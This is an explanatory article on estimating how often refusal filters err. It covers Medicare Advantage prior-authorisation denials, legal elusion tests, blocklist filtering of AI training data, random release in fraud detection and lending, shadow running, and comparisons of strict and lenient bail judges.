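Medicare Advantage plans are private health insurance funded by the US government, mainly for people over 65. Insurers can require doctors to get approval, called prior authorisation, before providing some services. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed a sample of the insurers' refusals for its report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022).

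The study covered denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. The inspector general sampled a smaller share of the denials from the busiest companies, to avoid burdening them with requests for files.

| Insurers | Eligible denials | Cases reviewed | Weight of each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with the most denials | 5,177 | 50 | 104 |
| Four in the middle | 4,582 | 77 | 60 |
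| Nine with the fewest | 2,514 | 120 | 21 |

An estimated 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95% interval: 8.9% to 19.3%), or about 1,600 denials in one week. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) gives the unweighted count as 33 out of 247, which is almost the same rate, but the researchers could not have known in advance that the weights would matter so little.

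Specialists in medical billing first checked each case against the coverage rules. If the decision depended on whether the patient needed the treatment, a doctor reviewed the medical records. If that doctor thought the treatment was necessary, a panel of three doctors had to agree before the case could count as a wrong denial. If the doctor thought it was unnecessary, the denial normally stood without going to a panel.

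This arrangement reduces the chance that one doctor's mistake will inflate the error rate, but it does less to catch wrong denials that the first doctor upheld. The reviewers also knew that the insurer had refused each request, and they had its explanation. These features could make the estimate too low. The estimate could also be too high if the reviewers were more generous than the rules required, although the panel was a safeguard against this.

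Clinical staff at the insurers review prior authorisation requests, so the 13.3% is not an error rate for software acting alone. The inspector general also sampled refusals to pay for care that patients already received, which relied more on automated claims processing. An estimated 18.1% of those refusals were wrong, with an interval of 11.7% to 26.8%. Some of the errors came from staff overlooking a document and others from faulty programming. One insurer said a single programming error might have affected 163 other payment requests.

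The payment sample also shows why an auditor must check what is logged as a refusal. Of the 250 entries the researchers drew, 67 were not eligible for the study. Some were duplicates, and others were bills that providers had sent only for record-keeping. After these exclusions, the estimated number of payment refusals fell from about 270,000 to 160,000.

AHIP, the insurers' trade group, said the study gave a misleading impression because insurers had approved 95% of prior authorisation requests in 2018. Both figures can be correct, because AHIP's 95% is a share of all requests, while the study's 13.3% is a share of denials. If insurers denied 5% of requests and 13.3% of those denials were wrong, about 0.7% of all requests would have been wrongly denied.

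Newer figures show how many requests insurers deny, but not how many denials are wrong. Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partially denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%, according to the health research group KFF (AHA, *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*, 2026). For 2025, a separate KFF analysis of 14 insurers across several kinds of plan found that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied 12% of standard requests (MedCity News, *KFF*, 2026). The two analyses used different data, so they do not show that the denial rate rose by half. Applying the 2019 error rate to the 2024 denials would give about 545,000 wrong ones, but that assumes neither the insurers nor their rules had changed in five years.

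### Discarded documents in lawsuits

In US lawsuits, each side may have to search millions of emails and hand over the relevant ones. Lawyers use search terms or software to discard most of the collection. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation, Part II* describes an "elusion test", in which lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones. The share that is relevant is the elusion rate. If we treat relevant documents as good cases and discarding as refusal, the elusion rate is the false discovery rate.

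Lawyers use "positive" differently, to describe finding a relevant document, so their "recall" is the share of all relevant documents that the search found. In the terms used here, that is one minus the false positive rate.

In a patent dispute over portable fans, Deal Genius tested a sample of its discarded documents in 2023, according to a court record published by FindLaw. It sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents and found two that were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. At that rate, the full set would contain about 490 relevant documents, but with only two in the sample, the 95% interval runs from about 60 to 1,780.

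Whether 490 missed documents is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the search found. If it had found 5,000, recall would be 91%, but if it had found 500, recall would be 50%. The elusion rate would be 0.08% in both cases. Errors in reading the sample also matter at such low rates. A reader who wrongly marked one irrelevant document in 1,000 as relevant would mark about two in this sample, even if the search had missed nothing.

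According to the law firm Sidley's account of the case, the discarded pile combined documents that matched no search term with documents that people had read and judged irrelevant. A single elusion rate doesn't show whether the mistakes came from the search terms or the human reviewers. To find out, the lawyers would need to record how each document reached the pile, then sample the two groups separately.

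Testing only the discarded documents can also make recall look too high, as ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* points out. Suppose reviewers marked 5,000 documents as relevant, but only 4,000 were. They also marked 1,000 relevant documents as irrelevant, and the software discarded another 490 relevant documents unread. An elusion test of only the unread documents would put recall at 5,000 / 5,490, or 91%. The true figure is 4,000 / 5,490, or 73%. ACEDS recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked relevant and those they marked irrelevant.

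Commercial software offers both kinds of test. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* recommends a version that samples all the documents and estimates recall, precision and the elusion rate. Grossman writes in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* that, as of January 2021, no recognised body had set standards for using this technology in lawsuits.

### Text removed from AI training data

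Developers of language models filter the web pages they use for training, and the removed pages usually still exist. When Google built C4, a large collection of web text for training, it removed every page that contained a word on a public blocklist, and no one reviewed the individual removals.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues recovered the pages a blocklist had removed by running the cleaning process again without it. They could do this without a log of refusals because the original web pages and the filtering rules were public. They took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and used software to sort them into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics.

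The researchers judged groups of pages instead of individual pages, and some pages in the other groups may have been offensive, so the remaining 69% is not a false discovery rate. They also read a random sample of 50 removed pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The blocklist had removed about 42% of pages that a classifier labelled as African American English and about 6% of pages labelled as white-aligned English.

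Later researchers tested such filters by training models with and without them. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) found that removing toxic text made models less likely to produce it but also worse at recognising it. So whether a removal was a mistake depends partly on what the developer wants the model to do.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They removed near-duplicate pages from dozens of web crawls, which are snapshots of many sites collected by a program. They started with the newest crawl and worked backwards, so a page in an old crawl survived only if no later crawl contained a close copy. This removed about 90% of the text in one crawl from 2013.

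The researchers trained one model on the text they had kept from that crawl and another on the text they had removed, after taking out duplicates within the removed text. The second model did better on their tests. They looked at the pages and found more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted writing in the kept text. They switched to removing duplicates within each crawl separately, which produced better models.

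This experiment compared the average value of two collections, so it can't identify which removals were mistakes. A page may be valuable if the collection has no other copy of it, even if a second copy would add nothing. The same team's 2025 FineWeb2 project used the number of copies of a page as one guide to how often to repeat it in training.

### Reviewers who share the filter's rulebook

Re-judging cannot reveal a mistake that the reviewers also make. Suppose that, besides the 150 posts the example filter removed by mistake, another 100 of its 600 removals were harmless posts that the rulebook wrongly bans. Reviewers who follow the rulebook will report a false discovery rate of 25%, however many cases they read. Counting every harmless post as a mistake gives a rate of 250 / 600, or 42%.

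The unemployment programme has this limitation. States investigate their own denials and, according to the Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement A* (2024), judge them against federal and state law, rules and official policy. Federal and state staff also review one another's completed audits. These reviews can show that a state misapplied its policy, but not that the policy itself is unfair.

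Internal review can also fail to prevent mistakes that outsiders later find. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5–10% of its draft decisions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often the appeals court sent cases back.

Outside reviewers can apply a different standard from the one used to refuse the cases, as they did in the Medicare study. Some insurers had refused CT scans because the patients had not first had an X-ray. An internal auditor using the insurers' criteria would have upheld these refusals. The inspector general's reviewers used Medicare's coverage rules, which did not require the X-ray, and counted the requests as valid.

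Even outside reviewers cannot always tell whether a refusal broke the rules. The agency that runs Medicare told the inspector general that insurers could add their own criteria if these were based on evidence and did not contradict its rules, but its guidance was too vague for the inspector general to tell whether some of the refusals were allowed. The 13.3% is therefore the share of denied requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, not necessarily the share of denials that broke the rules for insurers.

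If two people judge the same cases independently, their disagreements give a minimum rate of reviewer error. Suppose they disagree on 6% of cases and each case has one right answer. At least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 3%. It could be much higher, because two people with the same training may agree on a wrong answer. Planted cases with known answers measure reviewers' errors more directly, but only if someone outside the shared system decides the answers.

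Agarwal and colleagues also recommend varied reviewers, deliberately difficult test cases and regular replacement of the test set. If developers tune a filter to a known test set, the filter may do well on that set but badly on other cases. The researchers expect these measures to reduce shared mistakes but not eliminate them.

The company being audited shouldn't choose the sample size after seeing the results, because a small sample can hide a missed target. Suppose the company in the first example had promised a false discovery rate of no more than 20%. Its true rate is 25%, but its 100 reviews gave an interval of 18% to 32%, so it could say the audit had not proved a breach. Now suppose an outside body had required 300 reviews, split between the bands in the same proportions, and the reviewers had found the same shares of good cases. The interval would have been 22% to 28%, entirely above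 the promised limit.

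## Letting some refused cases through to see what happens

Re-judging refused loan applications can't show which applicants would have repaid. A payment company has the same problem, because it learns that a payment was fraudulent only if the payment goes through and the cardholder later disputes it.

A company can learn how refused cases would have turned out by accepting a random share of the cases it would normally refuse, or by running the filter for a while without letting it block anything. It can also plant cases whose correct answers it already knows, which is safer but only shows how the filter handles those cases.

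### Releasing a random share

Stripe processes online payments for businesses and has used random release to evaluate its fraud filter. Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk, explains the method using a model that scores each payment and blocks those above 50:

1. The filter scores a payment and reaches its normal decision.
2. If that decision is to refuse, the software draws a random number that gives the payment a small chance of release, such as 5%.
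3. The software accepts or blocks the payment according to the draw.
4. It logs the score, the normal decision, the probability of release and the final decision.
5. The company waits for any dispute, which can take two months, and adds the outcome.

In Manapat's invented example, the company receives a million payments. The filter scores 900,000 of them below 50, and 10,000 of those turn out to be fraudulent. The filter would refuse the other 100,000, but the company lets a random 5,000 of them through and finds that 4,000 are fraudulent.

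Precision is therefore about 4,000 / 5,000, or 80%. Each released payment represents 20 that the filter would refuse, so of the 100,000, about 80,000 are fraudulent and 20,000 are good. Recall is 80,000 / (80,000 + 10,000), or 89%, and the false positive rate is 20,000 / 910,000, or 2.2%.

As with re-judged samples, weighting also works when payments have different chances of release. Write pᵢ for the probability that the company releases payment i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the payment is fraudulent and 0 if it is good. The estimated number of fraudulent payments among those the filter would refuse is

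B = sum of yᵢ / pᵢ over the released payments

Payment i adds yᵢ / pᵢ to this sum with probability pᵢ and otherwise adds nothing. Its average contribution is pᵢ × yᵢ / pᵢ, which is yᵢ. On average, B therefore equals the true number of fraudulent payments, as long as every payment has some chance of release. If the filter would refuse R payments and there are m frauds among those it accepts, then

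- precision = B / R
- recall = B / (B + m)

With a flat 5% release rate, much of the money the company spends goes to payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends releasing more payments near the threshold, where the filter's decisions are least certain, and fewer as the score rises. The table applies this approach to the same 100,000 payments, with invented rates.

| Score | Payments the filter would refuse | Released | Fraud among those released | Weight of each | Estimated fraud |
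|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 | 40,000 | 3,200 (8%) | 1,920 | 12.5 | 24,000 |
| 60 to 80 | 30,000 | 900 (3%) | 810 | 33.3 | 27,000 |
| Above 80 | 30,000 | 300 (1%) | 290 | 100 | 29,000 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **4,400** | **3,020** | | **80,000** |

The company lets through about a quarter less fraud than it would at a flat 5%. The formula for separate score bands from the previous section gives a 95% margin of about 1,060 on the 80,000, compared with 980 at the flat rate.

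The same log can test thresholds that the company has never used. Manapat illustrates this with four payments whose outcomes are known.

| Score | Chance of acceptance | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Good | 1 |
| 45 | 100% | Fraud | 1 |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | Good | 4 |
| 65 | 20% | Fraud | 5 |

With a threshold of 50, the filter would block payments with a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 56%. The total weight of fraud is 6, so recall is 83%. Raising the threshold to 62 would increase precision to 100% and leave recall unchanged. Lowering it to 40 would give precision of 60% and recall of 100%. A real estimate would need far more than four payments, but the arithmetic would be the same.

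### When the probabilities are very small

If a company releases one in 10,000 of its highest-scoring payments, each released payment counts as 10,000 payments in its estimates. Manapat says Stripe's first estimates of precision and recall, calculated over the previous 90 days, jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window.

The variance of a single fraudulent payment's contribution to B is (1 − p) / p. It is 19 when p is 5%, 99 when p is 1%, and 9,999 when p is 0.01%.

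Suppose 10,000 of the 80,000 fraudulent payments score close to 100, and the company gives each of those 10,000 a one in 10,000 chance of release. On average, it will release one, but there is a 37% chance that it will release none, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. Even if its estimate for all other payments were exact, it would calculate a precision of 70% if it released none, 80% (the true figure) if it released one, and at least 90% if it released two or more.

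Raising the probability to one in 1,000 would reduce the 95% margin of error on precision to about six percentage points, but it would let through ten of these frauds instead of one.

Bottou and colleagues suggest another solution in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a paper on choosing advertisements for Bing. They drop cases whose weights exceed a limit, then calculate how much the missing cases could change the answer. In the example, the company would drop the 10,000 payments near 100 and report precision of between 70% and 80%. If most of the uncertainty comes from the dropped cases, the company needs to raise its lowest release probabilities. If most of it comes from sampling error, it can keep the same probabilities and collect more data.

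### Recording the probability at the time

Analysts can't reliably work out afterwards how likely staff were to let a case through, because staff may have acted on something the log omits. A random draw avoids this problem because the company sets the probability itself. Bottou and colleagues therefore conclude that the data must come from deliberate randomisation.

Researchers tested the method on the minimum scores that decide whether an advertisement appears in Bing's most prominent positions. For five weeks, the system multiplied these minimums by a random number, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7, for each page it served. The researchers used data from 22 million pages to predict the effect of lowering the minimums by 18%. They also made that change for a separate group of pages, and the results closely matched the prediction. This is good evidence for the arithmetic, but the stakes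 were low because an advertisement that missed the minimum could still appear at the side of the page.

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe ways such logs go wrong. Software may store a link to a customer's details instead of a copy, and those details may change before anyone analyses the decision. Another part of the system may override the choice. On the news site MSN, editors sometimes locked a story in place, and typical systems would record only the editors' choice, so the logged probability would belong to a decision that never took effect.

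Suppose the payment company selects 5,000 payments for release at 5%, but its fraud staff block 2,000 of them again, all fraudulent. The log then contains 3,000 released payments, 2,000 of them fraudulent. With weights of 20, the company would estimate 40,000 frauds instead of 80,000, which would halve the filter's estimated precision to 40% and reduce its estimated recall to 80%. An auditor could notice the problem because the weights of the released payments add up to 60,000, although the filter would have refused 100,000.

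Agarwal, Bird and colleagues built a system that calculates each random number from the identifiers of the decision and the application, and records which version of the decision rule it used. Anyone with these details can repeat the draw, so an auditor could check that a company had not replaced its random releases with cases that would make the filter look good.

The company also has to decide what counts as one case. A fraudster may try the same card ten times, and if each attempt had a separate 5% chance of release, at least one would get through 40% of the time. Manapat recommends releasing or blocking the whole checkout session together. This also keeps the company from counting related attempts as independent evidence.

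### Loans made without a credit score

Monedo, a company that made small consumer loans in Spain, collected a random sample of borrowers by granting 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, report that 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind on repayments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants whom Monedo accepted after scoring.

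The random sample includes people whom Monedo would have accepted anyway, so 66% is not the default rate among refused applicants. The paper allows a rough estimate of that rate, because it reports that Monedo historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If 39% of those it accepted defaulted, the default rate among the rest must have been between 73% and 84% to produce 66% overall. Between 16% and 27% of refusals would have been wrong.

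This estimate assumes that the random sample and the normally accepted borrowers came from similar groups of applicants. The data set contains only 18,047 refused applications, which would imply an acceptance rate of 69%. With that acceptance rate, the estimated default rate among refused applicants would exceed 100%. One likely explanation is that the data set leaves out many refusals.

Kozodoi and colleagues trained credit models on accepted borrowers and estimated the models' performance in the usual way, by testing them on other accepted borrowers. They then checked those estimates against the random sample.

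| Measure | Actual result in the random sample | Typical error when testing on accepted borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer | 80% | 12 percentage points |
| Default rate among the applicants the model rated safest | 24% | 3.6 percentage points |

Random guessing would score 50% on the first measure, so an error of 12 points is large. Kozodoi and colleagues warn that a lender relying on data from accepted borrowers could face many more defaults than it expected. They reduced the errors to about 1 point on both measures by filling in estimated outcomes for refused applicants, but they needed the random sample to confirm that this worked.

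Testing on accepted borrowers can also lead a lender to choose the wrong model. In an earlier paper by the same group, *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), one method trained the model as if every refused applicant had defaulted. This method did better than ignoring refused applicants in tests on accepted borrowers, but worse on an unbiased sample.

### Shadow running

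In shadow running, the filter checks every case and records which ones it would refuse, but the company lets them all through. The company can then observe all the outcomes and calculate the four error rates directly. In the formula above, every release probability is 1, so weights are unnecessary.

A British lender did something close to this in 1997. It accepted almost everyone who applied for one credit product and recorded whom its existing model would have refused. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) uses data on 12,208 applicants and counts a case as bad if it went to debt recovery within 12 months. A new model trained on the people the lender would normally have accepted appeared to classify 76% of applicants correctly, but the true figure across all applicants was 71%.

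They also sorted the 9,668 applicants from England and Wales into five equal groups by predicted risk. Their counts show what would have happened if the lender had refused one or more of the riskiest groups. The last two columns give their results for a model trained only on the remaining applicants.

| Applicants refused | False discovery rate | False positive rate | Recall | Model's accuracy on accepted applicants | Model's accuracy on all applicants |
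|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 45% | 13% | 33% | 75% | 72% |
| Riskiest two fifths | 49% | 29% | 61% | 79% | 72% |
| Riskiest three fifths | 54% | 49% | 82% | 83% | 71% |
| Riskiest four fifths | 61% | 73% | 94% | 89% | 70% |

Even in the riskiest fifth, 45% of applicants were good cases. The stricter the filter, the more testing on accepted applicants overstated the new model's accuracy. Crook and Banasik call this error "accept analysis delusion". Much of it arises because a strict filter leaves so few bad cases to identify. In the safest fifth, 89% of applicants were good, so a model that classified everyone as good would have matched the 89% in the bottom row.

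Network firewalls often have a log-only mode for the same purpose. Airlock's *Part 5*, a page in the guide to its web firewall, tells operators to collect logs first and look for legitimate sessions that the software marked as suspicious. They can then add exceptions and, once the results look right, let the firewall end sessions. This checks for false positives, but operators who read only the flagged sessions won't find attacks that the firewall missed.

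Access-control software such as SELinux, a security system for Linux, can also log actions that break its rules without blocking them. But the log may not match what happens once blocking begins. A program refused access to a folder might stop there, but in log-only mode it can continue and try to open 50 files inside. The log could then contain 51 apparent refusals where live blocking would produce one.

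People can also change their behaviour once a filter starts blocking. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models this by letting the mix of cases depend on the decision rule in use. During shadow running, nobody is refused, so people have no reason to adapt. Suppose 500 fraudsters each make one payment during shadow running, and the filter flags 450 of them. Once blocking begins, 90 of the 450 change their details and get through on a second attempt. The filter now stops 360 of the 500, so its recall per fraudster falls from 90% to 72%. If the company keeps releasing a small random share of refused payments after blocking begins, it can continue to measure false positives as behaviour changes.

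If a company runs a new filter in shadow mode while an existing filter still blocks payments, it sees no outcomes for the blocked payments and can't tell whether the new filter classified them correctly. To find out, it has to release some of them or turn off the old filter for the test.

### Planting cases with known answers

A company can measure some errors without releasing any real refused cases. It creates bad cases, sends them through the same route as real ones and counts how many the filter accepts. Airport security uses this method when it adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of ordinary bags.

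If a company plants 200 bad cases and the filter accepts 20, the false negative rate for those cases is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 15%. The company needs a separate record of which cases it planted, so that it can stop them before they do harm and leave them out of its other statistics. Neither the filter nor the staff who operate it should be able to tell which cases are planted.

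The result depends on which cases the company plants. Suppose it plants 100 frauds that follow a familiar pattern and 100 that follow a new one, and the filter catches 98 of the familiar frauds and 60 of the new ones. Recall on the planted set is 79%. Recall on real fraud would be about 94% if nine in ten real frauds follow the familiar pattern, but about 64% if nine in ten follow the new one. The company can't tell from this test which mix is realistic.

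Like Sabey's test attacks, planted bad cases provide no information about false positives. Planting good cases would help only a little, because an invented customer may lack the unusual but legitimate features that cause mistakes. For loans, planted applications can test whether a lender notices a forged payslip, but they can't show which real applicants would have repaid.

Auditors can test whether a log is complete by planting cases that the filter will refuse and checking that they appear in the log. If a company leaves out a random 10% of its refusals and an auditor plants 50 such cases, there is only about a 0.5% chance that all 50 will appear. A company that recognised the planted cases could defeat the test by logging all of them and omitting others.

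Random investigation can find false negatives among real cases. Insurers usually investigate the claims that look most suspicious, so they can learn the wrong pattern of fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends choosing some claims to investigate partly at random, with riskier-looking claims more likely to be chosen. This takes investigators' time but doesn't require the insurer to pay a claim it would otherwise have refused.

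### Costs and ethical objections

Releasing cases at random can cost money. Monedo's 1,967 unscored borrowers had about 530 more bad loans than they would have had at its normal borrowers' default rate. Assuming a loss of $200 per bad loan, the extra defaults cost about $106,000.

Other experiments suggest smaller losses. At Bing, randomising the minimum scores slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but made no statistically significant difference to clicks or revenue. *JUBILEE* (2026) simulated debt collection with a million borrowers at a time and found that randomising 8% of the existing system's decisions lowered its expected score by about 0.5%. The score measures simulated performance, and the study did not estimate the full effect on cash collected.

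A company can also set a limit on losses. Manapat gives the example of a risk team that deliberately lets through up to $10,000 of fraud a month. If each fraudulent payment in the earlier example cost $50, that budget would cover about 200 of them. The company could release a random 250 of the 100,000 payments and still estimate precision to within about five percentage points and recall to within about one.

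A limit on the company's losses does not protect everyone else. In the payment system that Manapat describes, the business that made the sale loses the money when a cardholder disputes a payment. The cardholder also has to notice the fraud and report it. A payment company that knowingly releases suspicious payments is therefore experimenting on people who may not have agreed to take part. It could reimburse the businesses, but cardholders would still have to dispute the payments.

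Borrowers take part more willingly because they asked for the loan, but a loan they can't repay may leave them worse off. A South African experiment provides some evidence on both sides. A lender identified 787 applicants whom it had rejected but considered potentially creditworthy. The lender excluded anyone a loan officer judged "egregiously uncreditworthy", according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa*. It then reconsidered a random portion of the group.

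Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Credit Access* (2007) found that people who received credit were employed more and experienced less hunger and poverty than those who did not. The loans also appeared to be profitable, though the research network J-PAL reports that they were much less profitable than loans to more creditworthy applicants and that borrowers felt more stress. These results weaken the objection that lending to refused applicants necessarily harms them. But they apply to people close to the lender's normal standard, so they would be weak support for lending to everyone, as Monedo did for its sample.

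Limiting release to cases near the threshold reduces the risk. In *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (2021), the decision-maker accepts everyone above a creditworthiness threshold, accepts people slightly below it with a set probability, and refuses everyone below a lower limit. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) adjusts the lower limit as new outcomes arrive. Raising this limit makes the experiment cheaper but leaves more refusals untested.

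Letting some refused cases through could cause irreparable harm. A court could not justify releasing a defendant it believed would kill someone just to test that belief, and an AI company should not answer a request for help with a biological weapon to find out what the user would do. In those cases the release probability has to be zero, and evidence has to come from another source. Engineers can sometimes get it safely, for example by running a refused command on a disposable copy of a database.

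Excluding cases also limits what the company can claim. Suppose the payment company had never released anything scoring above 80. It would estimate 51,000 frauds among the 70,000 payments scoring between 50 and 80, but it would not know how many of the 30,000 scoring above 80 were fraudulent. Its overall precision could be anywhere from 51%, if none were, to 81%, if all were. It could report precision of 73% for payments scoring between 50 and 80, but not for all its refusals.

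## Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

A court can't release defendants at random to check its judges' decisions, but its existing records may offer a partial substitute. A strict judge detains some defendants whom a lenient colleague would have released. If the two judges receive similar cases, the lenient judge's records show how such defendants behave after release.

### Contraction

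*The Selective Labels Problem* turned this idea into a method called contraction, which compares a model with human decision-makers using only cases whose outcomes are known. In this invented example, two judges each receive 100 similar defendants, and a bad case is a defendant who would not return to court.

| | Judge A (lenient) | Judge B (strict) |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 90 | 70 |
| Released and failed to appear | 18 | 10 |
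| Released and returned to court | 72 | 60 |
| Detained, outcome unknown | 10 | 30 |

An analyst wants to know whether a model would choose better than judge B while releasing the same share of defendants. The steps are:

1. Find the most lenient decision-maker, here judge A.
2. Take the 90 defendants whom judge A released.
3. Rank them by the model's estimate of their risk.
4. Remove the riskiest until the chosen release rate is reached. For a rate of 70%, the analyst removes 20 people and keeps 70.
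5. Count the failures among those who are left and divide by the full caseload of 100.

If 11 of the 20 people removed had failed to appear, 7 failures remain, a rate of 7%. Judge B's rate is 10%, so the model did better. The release rates have to match, because a judge who detained everyone would have no failures.

Contraction only removes people from a group whose outcomes are all known, so the analyst never has to guess an outcome. The method therefore works even if the judges noticed things in the courtroom that aren't in the data. *The Selective Labels Problem* reports tests of the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

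The method needs large caseloads. With 100 cases per judge, the three-point difference has a margin of error of about eight points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 cases each, the margin would be under two points.

Contraction also tests the model in combination with judge A, who has already detained ten people. If the model ranked all 100 defendants itself, it might place four of those ten among its safest 70. It would then drop the four riskiest of the 70 people that contraction kept. If one of those four had failed to appear, six known failures would remain, and the four people whom judge A detained could add up to four more. The model's own failure rate would be between 6% and 10%.

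The comparison gives no results for release rates above the most lenient judge's. In the example, we can't tell what would happen if a model released 95 of the 100, because at least five of them would be people judge A detained. The same problem arises when every judge refuses a certain kind of case. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that we then can't learn anything about that kind of case from differences between decision-makers without further assumptions.

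Mathioudakis's *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels* describes a method that does not need judges at each level of leniency. It estimates each defendant's risk from the recorded characteristics of people who were released, then uses those estimates to predict failures at any release rate. Unlike contraction, it assumes that the records contain everything relevant that the judges knew.

### Estimating how many refusals were wrong

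Contraction counts false negatives, but the same records also give a minimum number of false positives. At least 72 of judge A's 100 defendants were good cases. If judge B's defendants were similar, at least about 72 of them were good too. Judge B released only 60 good defendants, so at least about 12 of judge B's 30 detentions were wrong.

The upper limit comes from assuming that all ten people judge A detained would have returned to court. Each caseload would then contain 82 good cases, and 22 of judge B's detentions would have been wrong. Judge B's false discovery rate is therefore between 40% and 73%, and judge B's false positive rate is between 17% and 27%. Judge A's false discovery rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, because nobody more lenient handled similar cases.

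Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, analyse such comparisons with a standard tool from economics, the instrumental variable. This is something that changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome, here the assignment of a judge. With two judges and equal caseloads, their formula divides the difference in failures by the difference in releases:

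(18 − 10) / (90 − 70) = 8 / 20 = 40%

If judge A would release everyone whom judge B would release, 40% is the failure rate among the people they disagree about. Chen and colleagues work out when it would also be the failure rate for all defendants. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the judge's influence on the decision would have to be unrelated to the person's risk. The example breaks this condition, because the overall rate would be only 28% even if all ten people whom judge A detained would have failed to appear. Judges tend to disagree about borderline defendants, who may be riskier than average. Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong for most uses and derive ranges to use when it does not hold.

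All these comparisons depend on how cases reach the judges. If judge B worked in a court that handled more serious charges, the estimate of 12 wrong detentions could be far too high. An analyst can check whether defendants' ages, charges and criminal records differ between judges, but this won't detect differences that nobody recorded.

The 40% figure is also hard to interpret if judge A is more lenient than judge B about theft but stricter about drugs. Judge B would then release some people whom judge A would detain, and the subtraction would mix the two kinds of disagreement. *Leniency Designs*, by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, provides statistical checks of whether assignment is random and whether decision-makers' strictness is consistent enough on average.

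### Bail decisions in New York City

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether a model could improve on judges' bail decisions, using more than 500,000 New York City cases from between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, so the researchers trained their model to predict that. The model used information the judges had at the hearing, such as the current charge and criminal record, but not race, ethnicity or gender.

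In the study's simulations, detaining people according to the model's ranking could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the 2017 version of the study, gives a reduction of 11.1% for other types of crime.

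Both simulations release some people whom judges had jailed. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved, so the researchers estimated their behavior from that of released defendants with similar records. Contraction avoids this estimate but supports a narrower claim. When the model started with the people whom the most lenient judges released, it was better than stricter judges at choosing whom else to detain. Contraction can't confirm that the city could jail 41.9% fewer people, because that would mean releasing people whose outcomes are missing.

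Some evidence of judges' mistakes does not depend on the unknown outcomes of defendants they detained. Judges released about half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%. This group failed to appear 3.6 times as often as defendants overall.

One objection is that a judge who seems bad at predicting failures to appear may be trying to prevent violence or avoid racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues found that violent crime also fell in their simulations. When they kept Black and Hispanic defendants' share of the jailed population no higher than their share of all defendants, failures to appear still fell by 23.0%.

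Judges may also have had useful information that the model lacked. Ashesh Rambachan later tested whether private information or different priorities could explain the New York decisions. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports the resulting estimate that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This supports the claim that some judges make avoidable errors, but doesn't show whether most do.

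The study also treated each decision as a choice between release and jail. In practice, a judge can set bail, so some people were in jail because they could not pay it and not because the judge wanted to detain them. The simulations also assume that the court follows the model's ranking, but even an accurate model would change little if judges ignored it.

### Patients who never had the test

Doctors act as a filter when they decide which emergency patients to test for a blocked heart artery. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, then compared its predictions with doctors' decisions. They found that doctors tested many patients at predictably low risk, who gained little from testing, and left many high-risk patients untested.

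The later health of high-risk patients who went untested was still visible. Many died or had other serious cardiac events soon afterwards. This suggests that doctors had missed heart disease, but some patients may have been too frail for treatment, so a test might not have helped them.

To separate these explanations, the researchers compared hospital shifts. Some teams ordered more tests than others, and patients did not choose which team was working when they arrived. High-risk patients did better when they arrived during the shifts of teams that ordered more tests, while low-risk patients gained no clear benefit. This comparison is stronger than the one available for bail because deaths are recorded for all patients, tested or not, whereas a defendant in jail has no chance to miss a court date.

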